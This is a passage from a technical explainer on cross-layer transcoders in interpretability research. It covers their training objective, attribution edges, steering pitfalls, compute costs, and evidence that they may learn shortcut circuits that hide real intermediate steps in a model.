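In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), as in a crosscoder, each feature has a single activation that applies to many layers. But a CLT feature reads from only one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A Copenhagen feature in layer 1 can also account for what the MLPs of layers 2 and 3 write about Copenhagen, so the graph doesn't need a copy of the feature in each of those layers.

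### The training objective

Let x^ℓ be the residual vector that enters the MLP of layer ℓ, and y^ℓ the MLP's output. Ameisen and colleagues compute the activations of the features in layer ℓ as

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

JumpReLU keeps a value if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature, and otherwise replaces it with zero. The encoder has the same form as in a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs). The decoder is different, because it adds up contributions from the current layer and every earlier one:

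ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′ ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^{ℓ′}

A CLT has a separate decoder matrix for every pair of layers. If all the matrices from one layer to a later one were zero, the CLT would reduce to a set of PLTs. The 18-layer research model has no MLP in its first layer, so its CLT covers 17 layers. A feature in the first of these has 17 decoder vectors, and a feature in the last has one.

Training minimises the reconstruction error of all the MLP outputs plus a sparsity penalty:

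Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖D_i^ℓ‖ · a_i^ℓ)

D_i^ℓ is all the decoder vectors of feature i in layer ℓ, joined end to end into one vector. Its length is the joint norm from the previous section, which penalizes one shared feature less than separate copies. The tanh function rises almost in proportion to its input at first, then levels off at 1, and c determines how soon it levels off. With a large c, every clearly active feature adds about λ to the penalty, however strong it is and however many layers it writes to.

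A feature that never activates contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it may never learn anything useful. To counter this, *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2026) adds a third term to the loss that penalises a feature more the further its input falls below a threshold. This pushes unused features towards activating.

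### How training removes the copies

In the amplified case from earlier, three successive MLPs write 1.0, 0.5 and 0.75 along the Copenhagen direction v. Suppose that training has already produced a feature in layer 1 that has an activation of 1 on the city's name and reconstructs the first write. In layer 2, an error of 0.5 remains. Training could remove this error with a new feature in layer 2, or it could lengthen the decoder vector that leads from the existing feature to layer 2. The same choice arises for the 0.75 in layer 3. With λ and c both set to 1, the added penalties are:

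| Write to reconstruct | New feature in that layer | Longer decoder for the layer-1 feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in layer 2 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 in layer 3 | 0.64 | 0.07 |

Extending the existing feature adds about a tenth as much to the penalty as creating a separate one, partly because lengths in different layers combine like the sides of a right triangle, so 1.0 and 0.5 give a joint norm of 1.12 instead of 1.5. The tanh has also begun to level off at that norm. The total penalty is 1.86 for three separate features and 0.87 for the shared one. With c = 4, the penalties are 2.96 and 1.00, close to the number of features in each case.

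The same pressure removes a copy that already exists. Suppose layer 2 has its own Copenhagen feature that writes the full 0.5. If the layer-1 feature starts to write 0.1 there, the copy only needs to write 0.4. Any such split gives an equally good reconstruction, but the penalty falls steadily as more of the write moves to the layer-1 feature. Eventually the copy stops being active on this token, and training can use it for something else. A layer-2 feature can't take over a layer-1 feature's write to layer 1, because it has no decoder vector for that layer. The write therefore moves to the earliest feature that can predict it.

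A shared feature works only if its activation predicts the later writes. Suppose layer 3 writes its 0.75 on only half of the tokens that name Copenhagen, depending on information that attention brings in after layer 1. The layer-1 feature can't distinguish the two halves, so its best constant write is 0.375, which is wrong by 0.375 every time. A separate feature in layer 3 could remove this error, and training will create one if the improvement outweighs the extra penalty.

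The CLT learns this shared feature regardless of how the model came to write 1.0, 0.5 and 0.75. It would learn the same feature if the three layers had computed their parts independently, as in the joint case. The CLT can therefore represent cross-layer superposition with a single feature, but it can also skip a step that the model takes.

### One edge for several writes

A feature that writes to several layers can affect a later feature through all of them. The edge between the two has to add up these effects. For a source s in layer ℓ_s and a target t in layer ℓ_t on the same token, and leaving out attention and the frozen normalisation, the weight is

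edge(s → t) = a_s × (Σ_{ℓ_s ≤ ℓ < ℓ_t} d_s^ℓ) · e_t

where d_s^ℓ is the decoder vector that s has for layer ℓ and e_t is the encoder vector of t. If attention is involved, each decoder vector first passes through the matrix that carries its contribution to the target's location, and the sum is otherwise the same.

Suppose a Denmark feature in layer 4 reads v with a weight of 1. The edge from the layer-1 Copenhagen feature to this Denmark feature is 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 2.25. If the Denmark feature were in layer 3, the edge would be only 1.5, because the feature would read the stream before layer 3's MLP writes to it. A per-layer graph with three copies could need nine edges to connect the input to the layer-4 feature, while the cross-layer graph needs two.

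The summed edge doesn't show which layers supplied the effect. If a feature's decoder vectors for two layers point in opposite directions, their contributions can cancel out, leaving the feature with almost no edge to a later target even though it writes strongly to both layers. To see what each layer contributed, a researcher has to look at the separate terms of the sum.

### Counting an effect twice

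Ameisen and colleagues warn that steering a model by adding each of a CLT feature's decoder vectors to the residual stream at its layer can count the feature's effect twice. The vectors for later layers may reflect the model's response to the earlier ones, in which case the model will produce that response anyway.

The error can be large in the amplified case, where layers 2 and 3 each add half of what they receive. Doubling the Copenhagen feature should add 2.25 along v in total.

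| After layer | Intended addition | Addition if the decoder vectors go in at every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 + 0.5 from the decoder + 0.5 from the MLP = 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 2.0 + 0.75 from the decoder + 1.0 from the MLP = 3.75 |

The result is two thirds larger than intended, and the excess grows with each additional layer in the chain. In the joint case the MLPs don't respond to v, so the same procedure would add exactly 2.25. An experimenter who doesn't know which case applies can't correct for the error.

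Ameisen and colleagues use a method they call constrained patching. They record the MLP outputs from an ordinary run and choose a range of layers. Within that range, they fix each MLP's output at its recorded value plus the change in the feature's contribution. Since these MLPs can't respond to the intervention, intervening on layers 1 to 3 adds exactly 2.25. After the last layer in the range, the model runs normally.

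The method also blocks real effects inside the range. In the acronym example, features for the word "Analytics" mostly promote the answer DAG indirectly, through groups of features in layer 13 and beyond that promote its letters. If the range includes those layers, the later groups can't pass the change on. Steering the "Analytics" features should therefore affect the answer most when the range ends before layer 13. The researchers generally tried several ranges for each group and used the one with the largest effect on the answer. This makes an effect easier to detect, but it also makes the results look better than they would with a range fixed in advance.

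Some effects are also certain to appear, because if attention is frozen and the range ends at the target feature's layer, the change in the target follows from the same sum that defines the edge. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that such an experiment doesn't test the direct edge. If the graph shows that A activates B and B activates C, suppressing A will automatically reduce B, so the informative test is whether C falls too. They also describe iterative patching, which recomputes the transcoder's features within the range. This includes the indirect effects that constrained patching blocks, but errors can build up each time the features are encoded and decoded.

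Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, avoid the double count in another way. They worked with ESM2-8M, a six-layer model that predicts amino acids in proteins. They set selected features to high activations and computed a new final MLP output using only the decoder vectors for the last layer. Each feature then counts once, but any effect it has through intermediate layers is lost. They report that steering with CLT circuits beat steering with PLT circuits in 71% of cases. However, PLT features in early layers have no decoder vectors for the last layer, so they had to steer the PLT circuits through a layer-by-layer reconstruction. The result therefore depends on the steering method as well as the dictionary.

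### Do the graphs get better?

Anthropic's comparison is the most favourable to CLTs. On the 18-layer model, the CLT did better than the PLTs on every dictionary metric measured, including reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%, with an average of 88 active features per token. In the earlier pair of graphs for the answer "telephone", which cover only one prompt, completeness was nearly the same (0.80 with the CLT and 0.78 with PLTs), but the replacement score was 0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with PLTs, so the share of influence that started from errors fell from 63% to 39%. Ameisen and colleagues found that, across their test prompts, changing from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the graph scores more than any other methodological change. Adding features also helped a lot, with diminishing returns.

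Part of this advantage comes from the CLT's larger number of parameters. *The Circuits Research Landscape*, the joint replication on GPT-2 from August 2025, is better evidence for the design because it gave the PLTs four times as many features to compensate. This makes the parameter counts roughly equal, since in a 12-layer model a CLT has 90 encoder and decoder matrices and a set of PLTs has 24. The CLTs then kept only a modest lead in replacement score.

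In vision models there may be no advantage at all. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained both kinds of transcoder on a 12-layer image model, CLIP ViT-B/32, with 128 active features per token in each layer. The model divides an image into patches, each with its own token, and adds a class token whose final vector represents the whole image. The researchers replaced the MLPs of all 12 layers and measured how often the model still classified images correctly, in per cent:

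| Dataset | Original model | PLT, class token only | CLT, class token only | PLT, all tokens | CLT, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65 | 61.40 | 61.74 | 53.89 | 51.12 |
| COCO | 43.12 | 43.22 | 43.36 | 39.54 | 39.12 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42 | 80.46 | 80.86 | 70.10 | 68.90 |

CLTs were slightly ahead when they replaced the MLPs only on the class token. When the transcoders replaced the MLPs on every token, PLTs were ahead on all three datasets, by 0.4 to 2.8 points. When they replaced only the MLPs in the last five layers, still on every token, CLTs were ahead again, by up to one point.

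One possible reason is that each layer mostly writes something new for image patches, which leaves a CLT few repeated writes to merge. In a related image model, Chatzoudis and colleagues measured how much of each reconstructed MLP output came from the features of each layer. Most of it came from the same layer's features for patches, but from many layers' features for the class token. But classification accuracy doesn't measure graph quality, since two dictionaries with the same accuracy could still produce graphs with very different path lengths.

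The protein results of Tsui and colleagues show a much bigger difference. Both of their dictionaries had 3,200 features per layer, with 16 active for each amino acid. They reconstructed the MLPs layer by layer, took the attention outputs from the original model, and used the reconstructed final MLP output to decide whether a protein belonged to a given family. The average F1 score was 0.82 with the CLT, 0.50 with the PLTs and 0.92 with the original model. The difference was much smaller in predicting how mutations affect a protein's function, where the rank correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.41 with the CLT, 0.38 with the PLTs and 0.50 with the original model.

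The test may explain part of the large gap because it only measures reconstruction of the final MLP's output. The PLT can reconstruct that output only from the last layer's 16 active features, while the CLT can use the active features of all six layers, up to 96 in total. The CLT could therefore do better even if the model contained no repeated features.

### What does a CLT cost?

In a model with L layers, a CLT needs L(L + 1)/2 decoder matrices and a set of PLTs needs L. With the same number of features, the CLT has about L/2 times as many decoder parameters, and the same number of encoder parameters. Ameisen and colleagues estimated the compute for two of Google's open Gemma 2 models:

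| Model | Features | Training tokens | Operations | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | about 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | about 3,844 |

The second run takes about 18 times as much compute. More features and tokens account for a factor of 7.5. The rest presumably comes from the larger model, whose decoder vectors are longer and lead to more layers. The estimates assume the hardware reaches 50% of its theoretical speed, which communication between chips could make difficult. In Anthropic's implementation, each chip performs the same number of operations for a CLT as for PLTs, but using a CLT multiplies the network bandwidth each chip needs by the number of layers.

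Despite this, Ameisen and colleagues conclude that CLTs perform at least as well as PLTs for the same training compute, because a CLT needs far fewer features to reach a given level of performance. The result comes from one company's model and training code, and the researchers expect that PLTs can also produce interesting findings where they take less compute or are easier to build.

Much of the decoder's computation is avoidable, because nearly all features are zero on any one token and an ordinary matrix multiplication spends most of its time on those zeros. Ameisen and colleagues calculated that skipping them could cut a CLT's operations by a factor of up to half the number of layers, but had not implemented this. Draye and colleagues implemented it in their library, CLT-Forge, which starts with ordinary multiplication and switches to the sparse version once few enough features are active.

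With this library they trained a CLT for Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer model from Meta, with 65,536 features per layer. The CLT has around 20 billion parameters, while the model it describes has about one billion. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s. Training also requires storing the inputs and outputs of every MLP, which would have taken up about 20 terabytes uncompressed. The library reduced this to around 4 terabytes with a compression method that stores each number in eight bits and introduces an error of 12.5%.

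Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for their CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama. This shows that an academic group can train a CLT that produces fairly complete graphs. But they didn't train PLTs for comparison. They tried training for the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable and noisy, so the library minimises reconstruction error instead.

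### One activation budget for all layers

A CLT must also divide its active features among the layers. With a penalty such as tanh, training determines the division, but researchers can't choose the total in advance. They have to adjust the penalty's weight λ and retrain until the total is about right, which takes a lot of compute for a large CLT. TopK instead keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. If it applies to each layer separately, easy and difficult layers get the same number.

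Zhuo and colleagues developed Cross-Layer TopK to avoid both problems. For each token, it ranks the features of all layers together and keeps the K with the highest scores. A feature's score is its activation multiplied by the joint norm of its decoder vectors, which measures how much it would write to all layers combined. Suppose the two best scores are 5 and 4 in one layer and 1 and 0.5 in another. Allowing one feature per layer would keep the features that score 5 and 1, while a shared budget of two would keep those that score 5 and 4.

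The researchers tested this on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, with 32,768 features per layer and a budget of 360 active features per token. Unexplained variance is the share of variation in the MLP outputs that the transcoder does not reproduce, averaged over the layers. Both scores are averaged over the same 100 prompts.

| Transcoder | Active features | Unexplained variance | Replacement | Completeness |
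|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

All four are CLTs. "Per-Layer TopK" refers only to the budget of ten active features in each layer, and its features still write to all later layers. The difference between 0.577 and 0.617 therefore shows the benefit of a shared budget and isn't evidence that CLTs are better than PLTs.

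Cross-Layer BatchTopK applies its limit on active features across many tokens as well as across layers. It reached 26.98% during training, slightly better than Cross-Layer TopK. But it can't rank a whole batch when it analyses a single prompt, so it uses fixed thresholds instead. These were too high and left fewer features active. The JumpReLU version had 41.2% inactive features, compared with about 3% for the TopK versions. Its penalty, taken from Google DeepMind's 2025 technical paper on Gemma Scope 2, is a quadratic function of the distance from a target number of active features, so the result doesn't test Anthropic's tanh penalty.

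Better reconstruction doesn't always mean a more complete graph. JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active features. Two other versions can be compared without this difference because both have 360 active features. The one with the better reconstruction left only 0.57 percentage points less variance unexplained, and its replacement score was 0.04 higher. That is a useful gain, though the published averages have no error bars.

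A fixed number of active features also makes sparse decoding simpler. On 128 GPUs, the time for one training step fell from 1.025 to 0.355 seconds, a 2.9x speedup. Part of this speedup came from dividing the decoder differently among the GPUs, which alone reduced the time to 0.552 seconds using ordinary multiplication that doesn't skip zeros.

Larger dictionaries reduce unexplained variance slowly. It fell by about 11% with each doubling of the number of features, and if that trend continued, halving it would take roughly 76 times as many features. It also fell by about 9% with each doubling of the number of active features.

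The shared budget gives more features to layers that are harder to reconstruct. With ten features in every layer, unexplained variance was about 5% to 12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Cross-Layer TopK assigned between 12 and 14 active features to most of layers 10 to 22, with a peak of 14.36 in layer 16. The number then fell towards the end of the model, to 0.90 in layer 36.

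Difficulty doesn't explain the whole pattern, because layer 3 is easy to reconstruct but still received 13.8 active features. An early feature can write to all later layers with little extra penalty, so it is more useful for reconstruction than a late one. The last layers have few active features because earlier features already reconstruct part of their output. The same shift toward earlier features removed the Copenhagen copies, and here it occurs across the whole model.

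The shared budget improved reconstruction in the first 27 of the 36 layers, by as much as 2.0 percentage points in layer 1. It worsened reconstruction in each of the last nine, by as much as 2.2 points in layer 35. Features that promote particular next words are common in late layers, so improving average reconstruction can lose detail about how the model produces its final answer.

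## Can a cross-layer feature hide a step the model really takes?

Training a CLT shifts each write to the earliest feature that can predict it. If a later MLP only repeats what an earlier one wrote, this removes a copy. But the later MLP may turn an intermediate result into something new, and a CLT can assign that write to the early feature too. Suppose features A produce features B in the model, and B produce C. A CLT graph may show A producing B and, separately, A producing C, so that B appears to play no part in producing C. The Copenhagen graph may contain an example, since the loop through Denmark is missing from its cross-layer version.

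Lange and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* that the training objective encourages cross-layer transcoders to hide steps the model really takes. Their clearest evidence comes from a tiny network whose weights they set by hand, so the real steps are known. The evidence from language models is more indirect.

### A two-step circuit with known weights

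The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network has two MLP layers with residual connections and no attention. The first layer has four neurons, e to h, two for each pair, and each neuron detects one of the two ways its pair can differ. The second layer has one neuron, i, which is active only if both pairs differ.

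| Neuron | Formula | a=1, b=−1, c=−1, d=1 | a=1, b=−1, c=1, d=1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | ReLU(a − b − 1) | 1 | 1 |
| f | ReLU(b − a − 1) | 0 | 0 |
| g | ReLU(c − d − 1) | 0 | 0 |
| h | ReLU(d − c − 1) | 1 | 0 |
| i | ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1) | 1 | 0 |

The four inputs, the four intermediate results and the final result each have their own direction in the residual stream. Lange and colleagues recorded what went into and came out of both MLPs for all 16 possible inputs, then trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on these recordings, along with PLTs for comparison. Both kinds of transcoder reconstructed the MLP outputs perfectly.

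The PLTs recovered both steps. The second-layer transcoder was active only on inputs that make the whole expression true, and it read only from the directions of e, f, g and h. It could instead have produced the correct output by reading directly from a, b, c and d, which are still in the residual stream at that point, but those would have been the wrong inputs.

With enough features and sparsity pressure, the CLT stopped using second-layer features. Eight first-layer features reconstructed everything, including the output of neuron i, which they wrote through their second-layer decoder vectors. Four of them correspond to the four inputs that make the expression true, and each writes both the intermediate results and the final answer. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel unwanted contributions. A graph built from these features therefore has no path from the intermediate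 results to the answer.

A simplified version shows how one layer can do the work of two. Take a feature that computes

ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3)

For the input in the third column of the table, the sum before subtracting 3 is 4, so the feature activates at 1. For the other 15 inputs, the sum is at most 2, so the feature stays at zero. Three similar features cover the other three true cases, and the four activations add up to i on every input. Together, the four features form a lookup table with one entry for each combination that gives the answer "true".

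The lookup table and the original network behave differently when we change the intermediate results. If we erase e, f, g and h between the layers, neuron i receives no input and stays at zero, but the lookup features have already written their output, so they still produce a 1. Lange and colleagues confirmed that cutting this connection breaks the original network, which is why they call the CLT unfaithful despite its perfect reconstruction.

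A commenter on the work wanted to see the CLT fail on new inputs, such as numbers other than 1 and −1, because a wrong circuit matters mainly if it leads to wrong predictions. The researchers agreed that the test would be interesting, but replied that two procedures can agree on every input and still be different, as repeated addition and written multiplication do. The simplified lookup table illustrates their point. It matches the original for all values between −1 and 1, not just for the 16 training inputs, so the two can differ only outside that range. With a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 0, for example, neuron i has an activation of 1 and the lookup table gives 0. The trained CLT has different weights and might fail sooner.

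A more serious limitation is that with only 16 inputs, a lookup table is easy to build. If the expression joined ten XORs instead of two, the two-step network would need 21 neurons, while a table with one entry per true case would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 features. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts may be infeasible on realistic data, which would make a CLT more likely to represent the real steps.

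### Why training favours the shortcut

In principle, a single layer with enough neurons can approximate what a deeper network computes in several steps, though it usually needs many more neurons. A sparsity penalty ought to discourage this, but Lange and colleagues argue that once an early feature is active, writing to additional layers adds almost nothing to the penalty.

Equal writes to 16 layers raise the joint norm only 4 times, not 16, and the tanh makes them cheaper still. For an activation of 1 and writes of length 1, with λ and c both set to 1, the penalties are:

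| Features | Penalty |
|---|---|
| One feature that writes to one layer | tanh(1) = 0.76 |
| One feature that writes to 16 layers | tanh(4) = 1.00 |
| 16 features that write to one layer each | 16 × tanh(1) = 12.19 |

Fifteen extra writes add 0.24 to the penalty, and fifteen extra features add 11.42, about 48 times as much. A CLT that uses TopK has no such penalty, so it doesn't penalize extra writes. In Cross-Layer TopK, extra writes can even help a feature stay active, because Zhuo and colleagues rank features by activation times joint norm.

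The discount is the same whether the later writes are copies or a real step.

A shortcut can write to a later layer without an extra active feature there, but the early layer must also detect when that write will happen, which can require more active features. In the toy model, the original has three active neurons on the four true inputs, while the trained CLT has one active feature. On the other twelve inputs, the original has at most one active neuron, while the CLT has two or three active features. Averaged over all 16 inputs, the original has 1.25 active neurons and the CLT has about two active features.

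By that count, the faithful solution is sparser. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers standardised the activations before training, which turns a zero output into a nonzero target that features may have to produce. They also adjusted the penalty to get an average of about two. Still, the experiment is better evidence that training can arrive at a shortcut than that the shortcut is always the sparsest solution.

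Attention also limits these shortcuts, because an early feature can't predict writes that depend on information attention brings in later. The toy model has no attention, so the CLT is unusually free to assign everything to early features.

### Early layers in GPT-2 and Gemma

If CLTs take shortcuts in language models, their early layers should have a disproportionate share of the active features. Lange and colleagues tested this on GPT2-small with a CLT and a set of PLTs, each trained on 100 million tokens of web text with about 10,000 features per layer. They aimed for 12 to 15 active features per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, and the last layers had especially few.

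PLTs are usually trained independently, which could have spread active features more evenly across layers regardless of the design. The researchers therefore trained their PLTs together, with one loss summed over all layers. The number of active features still stayed similar from layer to layer, so the imbalance in the CLT doesn't simply reflect how hard each layer is to reconstruct.

Zhuo and colleagues saw a related decline towards the last layers of a much larger model. But a CLT that merged only genuine copies, as it is designed to do, would also have fewer features in late layers. So the imbalance shows that early features have taken over later writes, but not whether those writes were copies or new steps.

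The second experiment measured attribution in Gemma-2-2B. For each prompt, the researchers added up the positive edges that start from features in the first layer, then in the first two layers, and so on, as a share of the total. With PLTs, this share grew roughly linearly with depth. With the CLT, nearly all of the total came from the first two layers.

Part of this result follows from how a CLT assigns credit. In the amplified case from earlier, three copies of a Copenhagen feature write 1.0, 0.5 and 0.75. A per-layer graph assigns 44% of the total to the first layer and 67% to the first two combined. A cross-layer graph assigns all of it to the first layer, even though the later copies add no new information that the CLT could have skipped.

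The two Gemma dictionaries also came from different teams. Hanna and Piotrowski trained the CLT, while the PLTs came from Google's Gemma Scope collection, so differences in training data, size or sparsity may have contributed. The write-up also lists 60 prompts in the text but 45 in the figure caption. The GPT-2 comparison is therefore more reliable, since one team trained both kinds of dictionary under matched conditions.

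Other CLTs don't always rely so heavily on the first layers. The interpretability company Goodfire trained one for GPT2-small with 49,152 features per layer and tested it on a task for which earlier research had identified the neurons responsible. The prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. In the graph for this prompt in Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, active features are densest in the later layers, and the feature with the strongest edge to the answer "18" is in layer 8.

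These later features still don't closely reproduce the known mechanism. The original neurons compare the two years, so the completions they promote change with the starting year. The layer-8 feature promotes large numbers whatever the starting year, so it can promote 62 after 1790. Another feature has an effect only for starting years from 6 to 14, and promotes completions from about 10 to 30. Many features like this could together imitate a comparison, as a lookup table would.

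That reading is speculative. Goodfire selected its features using a single prompt and chose the clearest examples by hand, and a feature that seems insensitive to the starting year may work with others that do respond to it. Still, the case shows that active features in late layers do not guarantee that a CLT has captured the model's own procedure.

### What happens after "sublicense, and/or"

The two kinds of graph directly contradict each other in an example Lange and colleagues took from the MIT licence, a short legal text that accompanies much software. After the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. The researchers wanted to know whether it does this purely from memory or also uses its general knowledge of language.

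In the per-layer graph, two groups of late features work together. One promotes forms of the word "sell", and its inputs include features for "and/or" and for software licences. The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, such as "edit", "build" and "install". Words of the licence also connect directly to the "sell" group, which may reflect memorisation. On this account, the model uses its ordinary grammar and corrects the result from memory.

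The cross-layer graph also has a "sell" feature and a feature that is active at exactly the commas in this list of verbs. Both connect mainly to features in the first two layers, and those earlier features either identify individual tokens or are active almost everywhere. The researchers found no counterpart to the present-tense group. Someone who saw only this graph would conclude that the model had memorised the text.

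To test whether the verb features are specific to the licence, Lange and colleagues had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active at the expected place in 11 of the first 20 and in none of the others. They then steered two of these features, in layers 22 and 25, by a factor of −0.7, and the prediction changed from "sell" to "selling". They also invented a licence with its own list of verbs. The same features were active there, and steering them shifted the predictions towards forms such as "publishing" and "printing".

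They conclude that the CLT has erased a real intermediate step. The verb features respond to new lists as well as to memorised text. If they were active only on memorised text, merging them into a feature for the MIT licence might be defensible.

The steering results are weaker support for this than they appear. Both features are near the end of a 26-layer model, and their decoder vectors promote present-tense verbs, so reversing either feature should make those verbs less likely whether or not the model itself computes anything like "this is a list of present-tense verbs". The 20 new prompts are more informative because they concern when the features activate, though 11 out of 20 is far from a complete detector. The CLT again came from another team, so the missing feature might be a gap in that particular dictionary. A commenter raised roughly this point, and the researchers answered that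 the penalty makes such gaps systematic, but they were still working on further case studies to support that claim.

They also mention that CLTs fail on memorised sequences, but they can't yet explain why. This doesn't fit well with the idea that CLTs are biased towards lookup tables, because a lookup table should work best on memorised text.

Lange and colleagues concede that the CLT may be right and the model may really have memorised the licence, in which case the general mechanism in the PLTs is an artefact. Without knowing the true circuit, we can't tell from the difference between two approximations which one is wrong.

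### Single-layer transcoders can be wrong too

Inventing structure is a real possibility for PLTs. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, gives an example with just one layer. The network outputs the absolute value of each of its inputs, using two neurons per input:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

On random data, a transcoder trained with a tanh penalty easily finds these neurons. Olah then made 5% of the training examples identical, with a 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned a new feature that is active on this repeated example and writes all three outputs. The three features that should have handled it shifted so they were no longer active on it.

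The network has no special mechanism for that example, so the transcoder has memorised something the network didn't. This happens for much the same reason as in a CLT. Under the penalty used above, three separate features, each with a write of length 1, have a total penalty of 3 × tanh(1) = 2.28. One feature that writes all three has a joint norm of √3 and a penalty of tanh(√3) = 0.94. The combined writes here go to different directions in the same layer, rather than to different layers as in a CLT.

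The transcoder's output is correct on the repeated example but becomes wrong when we change the example slightly. Suppose the memorised feature computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the first three inputs, and writes its activation to all three outputs. If we lower x₃ from 1 to 0.9, the original network lowers only the third output. The transcoder, with its three ordinary features inactive, lowers all three to 0.9. An attribution graph would also trace each output to all three inputs, although each output depends on only one of them in the original network.

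Olah found that these features form when the training data repeats an example and the penalty rewards sparsity, and that the product of the two determines how strong the effect is. The MIT licence may be one such repeated example in real training data, since many software projects include it word for word. If so, either kind of transcoder could memorise parts of it that the model handles in a more general way. Olah calls the results preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in them. An absolute-value network is also even less like a language model than the Boolean one.

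A CLT can misrepresent the model's computation more than a PLT can. A PLT has to match the model one MLP at a time. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting algorithms to match in memory after every step, in which case they would probably be the same algorithm. A PLT can still misrepresent what happens within a layer, or read from the wrong earlier results. A CLT is less constrained because a feature in layer 1 that predicts the output of layer 10 can replace everything in between, and training does not test whether the intermediate results affected that output.

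More direct measurements show that, even for one layer, good reconstruction does not guarantee that the learned features match the true ones. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a test network whose true features are known in advance. A transcoder reached a normalised error of 0.01, yet its output vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones (an angle of about 45 degrees). The decoder vectors of an SAE did worse, at 0.465.

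However, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features in language models are single neurons of the original model "in disguise". A feature that matches a neuron is unlikely to be an artifact of the transcoder, but this general finding doesn't establish that the verb features in the licence graph match neurons.

The same paper compares transcoders with sparsified MLPs, which keep the model's own neurons but let fewer of them be active. Transcoders reconstructed individual MLP outputs about as well as some of the sparsified MLPs did. But replacing MLPs throughout the model with transcoders changed its predictions much more than using those sparsified MLPs did. The sparsified MLPs had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained partly to match the original model's predictions.

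If CLTs were much less faithful than PLTs overall, their replacement models should respond less like the original model to the same perturbation. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on their 18-layer model. One layer after a perturbation, the changes in the CLT's local replacement model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with those in the original, and the match became much worse in later layers. PLTs had broadly similar cosine similarities. The PLTs' squared error was lower after one layer, but in the largest dictionaries it then grew slightly faster than the CLT's.

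These averages are some reassurance that CLTs don't distort the model far more than PLTs do, but they could easily miss a skipped step. In the Boolean network, changing a from 1 to −1 has the same effect on the answer in the original and in the CLT, because the lookup table covers both inputs. The effects differ only when the perturbation changes e, f, g or h but not the inputs.

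## How can a redundant copy be told from a real step?

In the Boolean network from *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, erasing the intermediate results exposes the CLT's shortcut, while changing the inputs does not. The same idea works in a language model, where an experimenter can remove an earlier layer's write from a later layer's input and see whether the later layer still writes the same thing. A quicker check is to compare the directions in which the two layers write, but the two tests can give opposite results.

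### Comparing directions

Lange and colleagues suggest a simple diagnostic, which is to compare the directions that an earlier and a later layer write along. If the directions are the same, the later layer is probably reinforcing the same feature. If they are nearly perpendicular, Lange and colleagues consider this unambiguous evidence that the later layer transformed one feature into another.

Perpendicular directions do not prove that a later feature was computed from an earlier one. Suppose layer 1 recognises Copenhagen and writes the direction v, while layer 3 determines from the first half of the prompt that the answer is a country and writes w. The two directions are perpendicular, but layer 3 never used v, so there is no step from one to the other. An MLP can also relay a feature unmodified in a new direction, as Lindsey and colleagues observed, and the direction test would wrongly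 count this as a transformation.

Features in different layers can also have parallel directions without being redundant. For example, a later layer might write more of v only when attention has brought in information that the question is about Copenhagen, so the write depends on new information. Comparing activations over many texts would help detect this, because the later feature would be active on only some of the tokens that activate the earlier one.

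### Hiding the earlier write

The test that Lange and colleagues recommend most strongly is to break the connection between the layers. The experimenter first runs the model normally and records how much of v each layer writes. In a second run, each later MLP receives a copy of the residual vector without the earlier writes, and its output goes into the unedited stream:

next layer's x_pre = x_mid + MLP(x_mid − c·v)

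Here c is the amount of v that earlier layers have written. The stream itself keeps v, so the test removes only the later MLPs' access to it. For the four invented cases from earlier, the results are:

| Case | Direction of later writes | Normal total | Total with reads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried | no later writes | 1.0 along v | 1.0 |
| Joint | same | 2.0 along v | 2.0 |
| Amplified | same | 2.25 along v | 1.0 |
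| Transformed | perpendicular | 1.0 along w | 0 |

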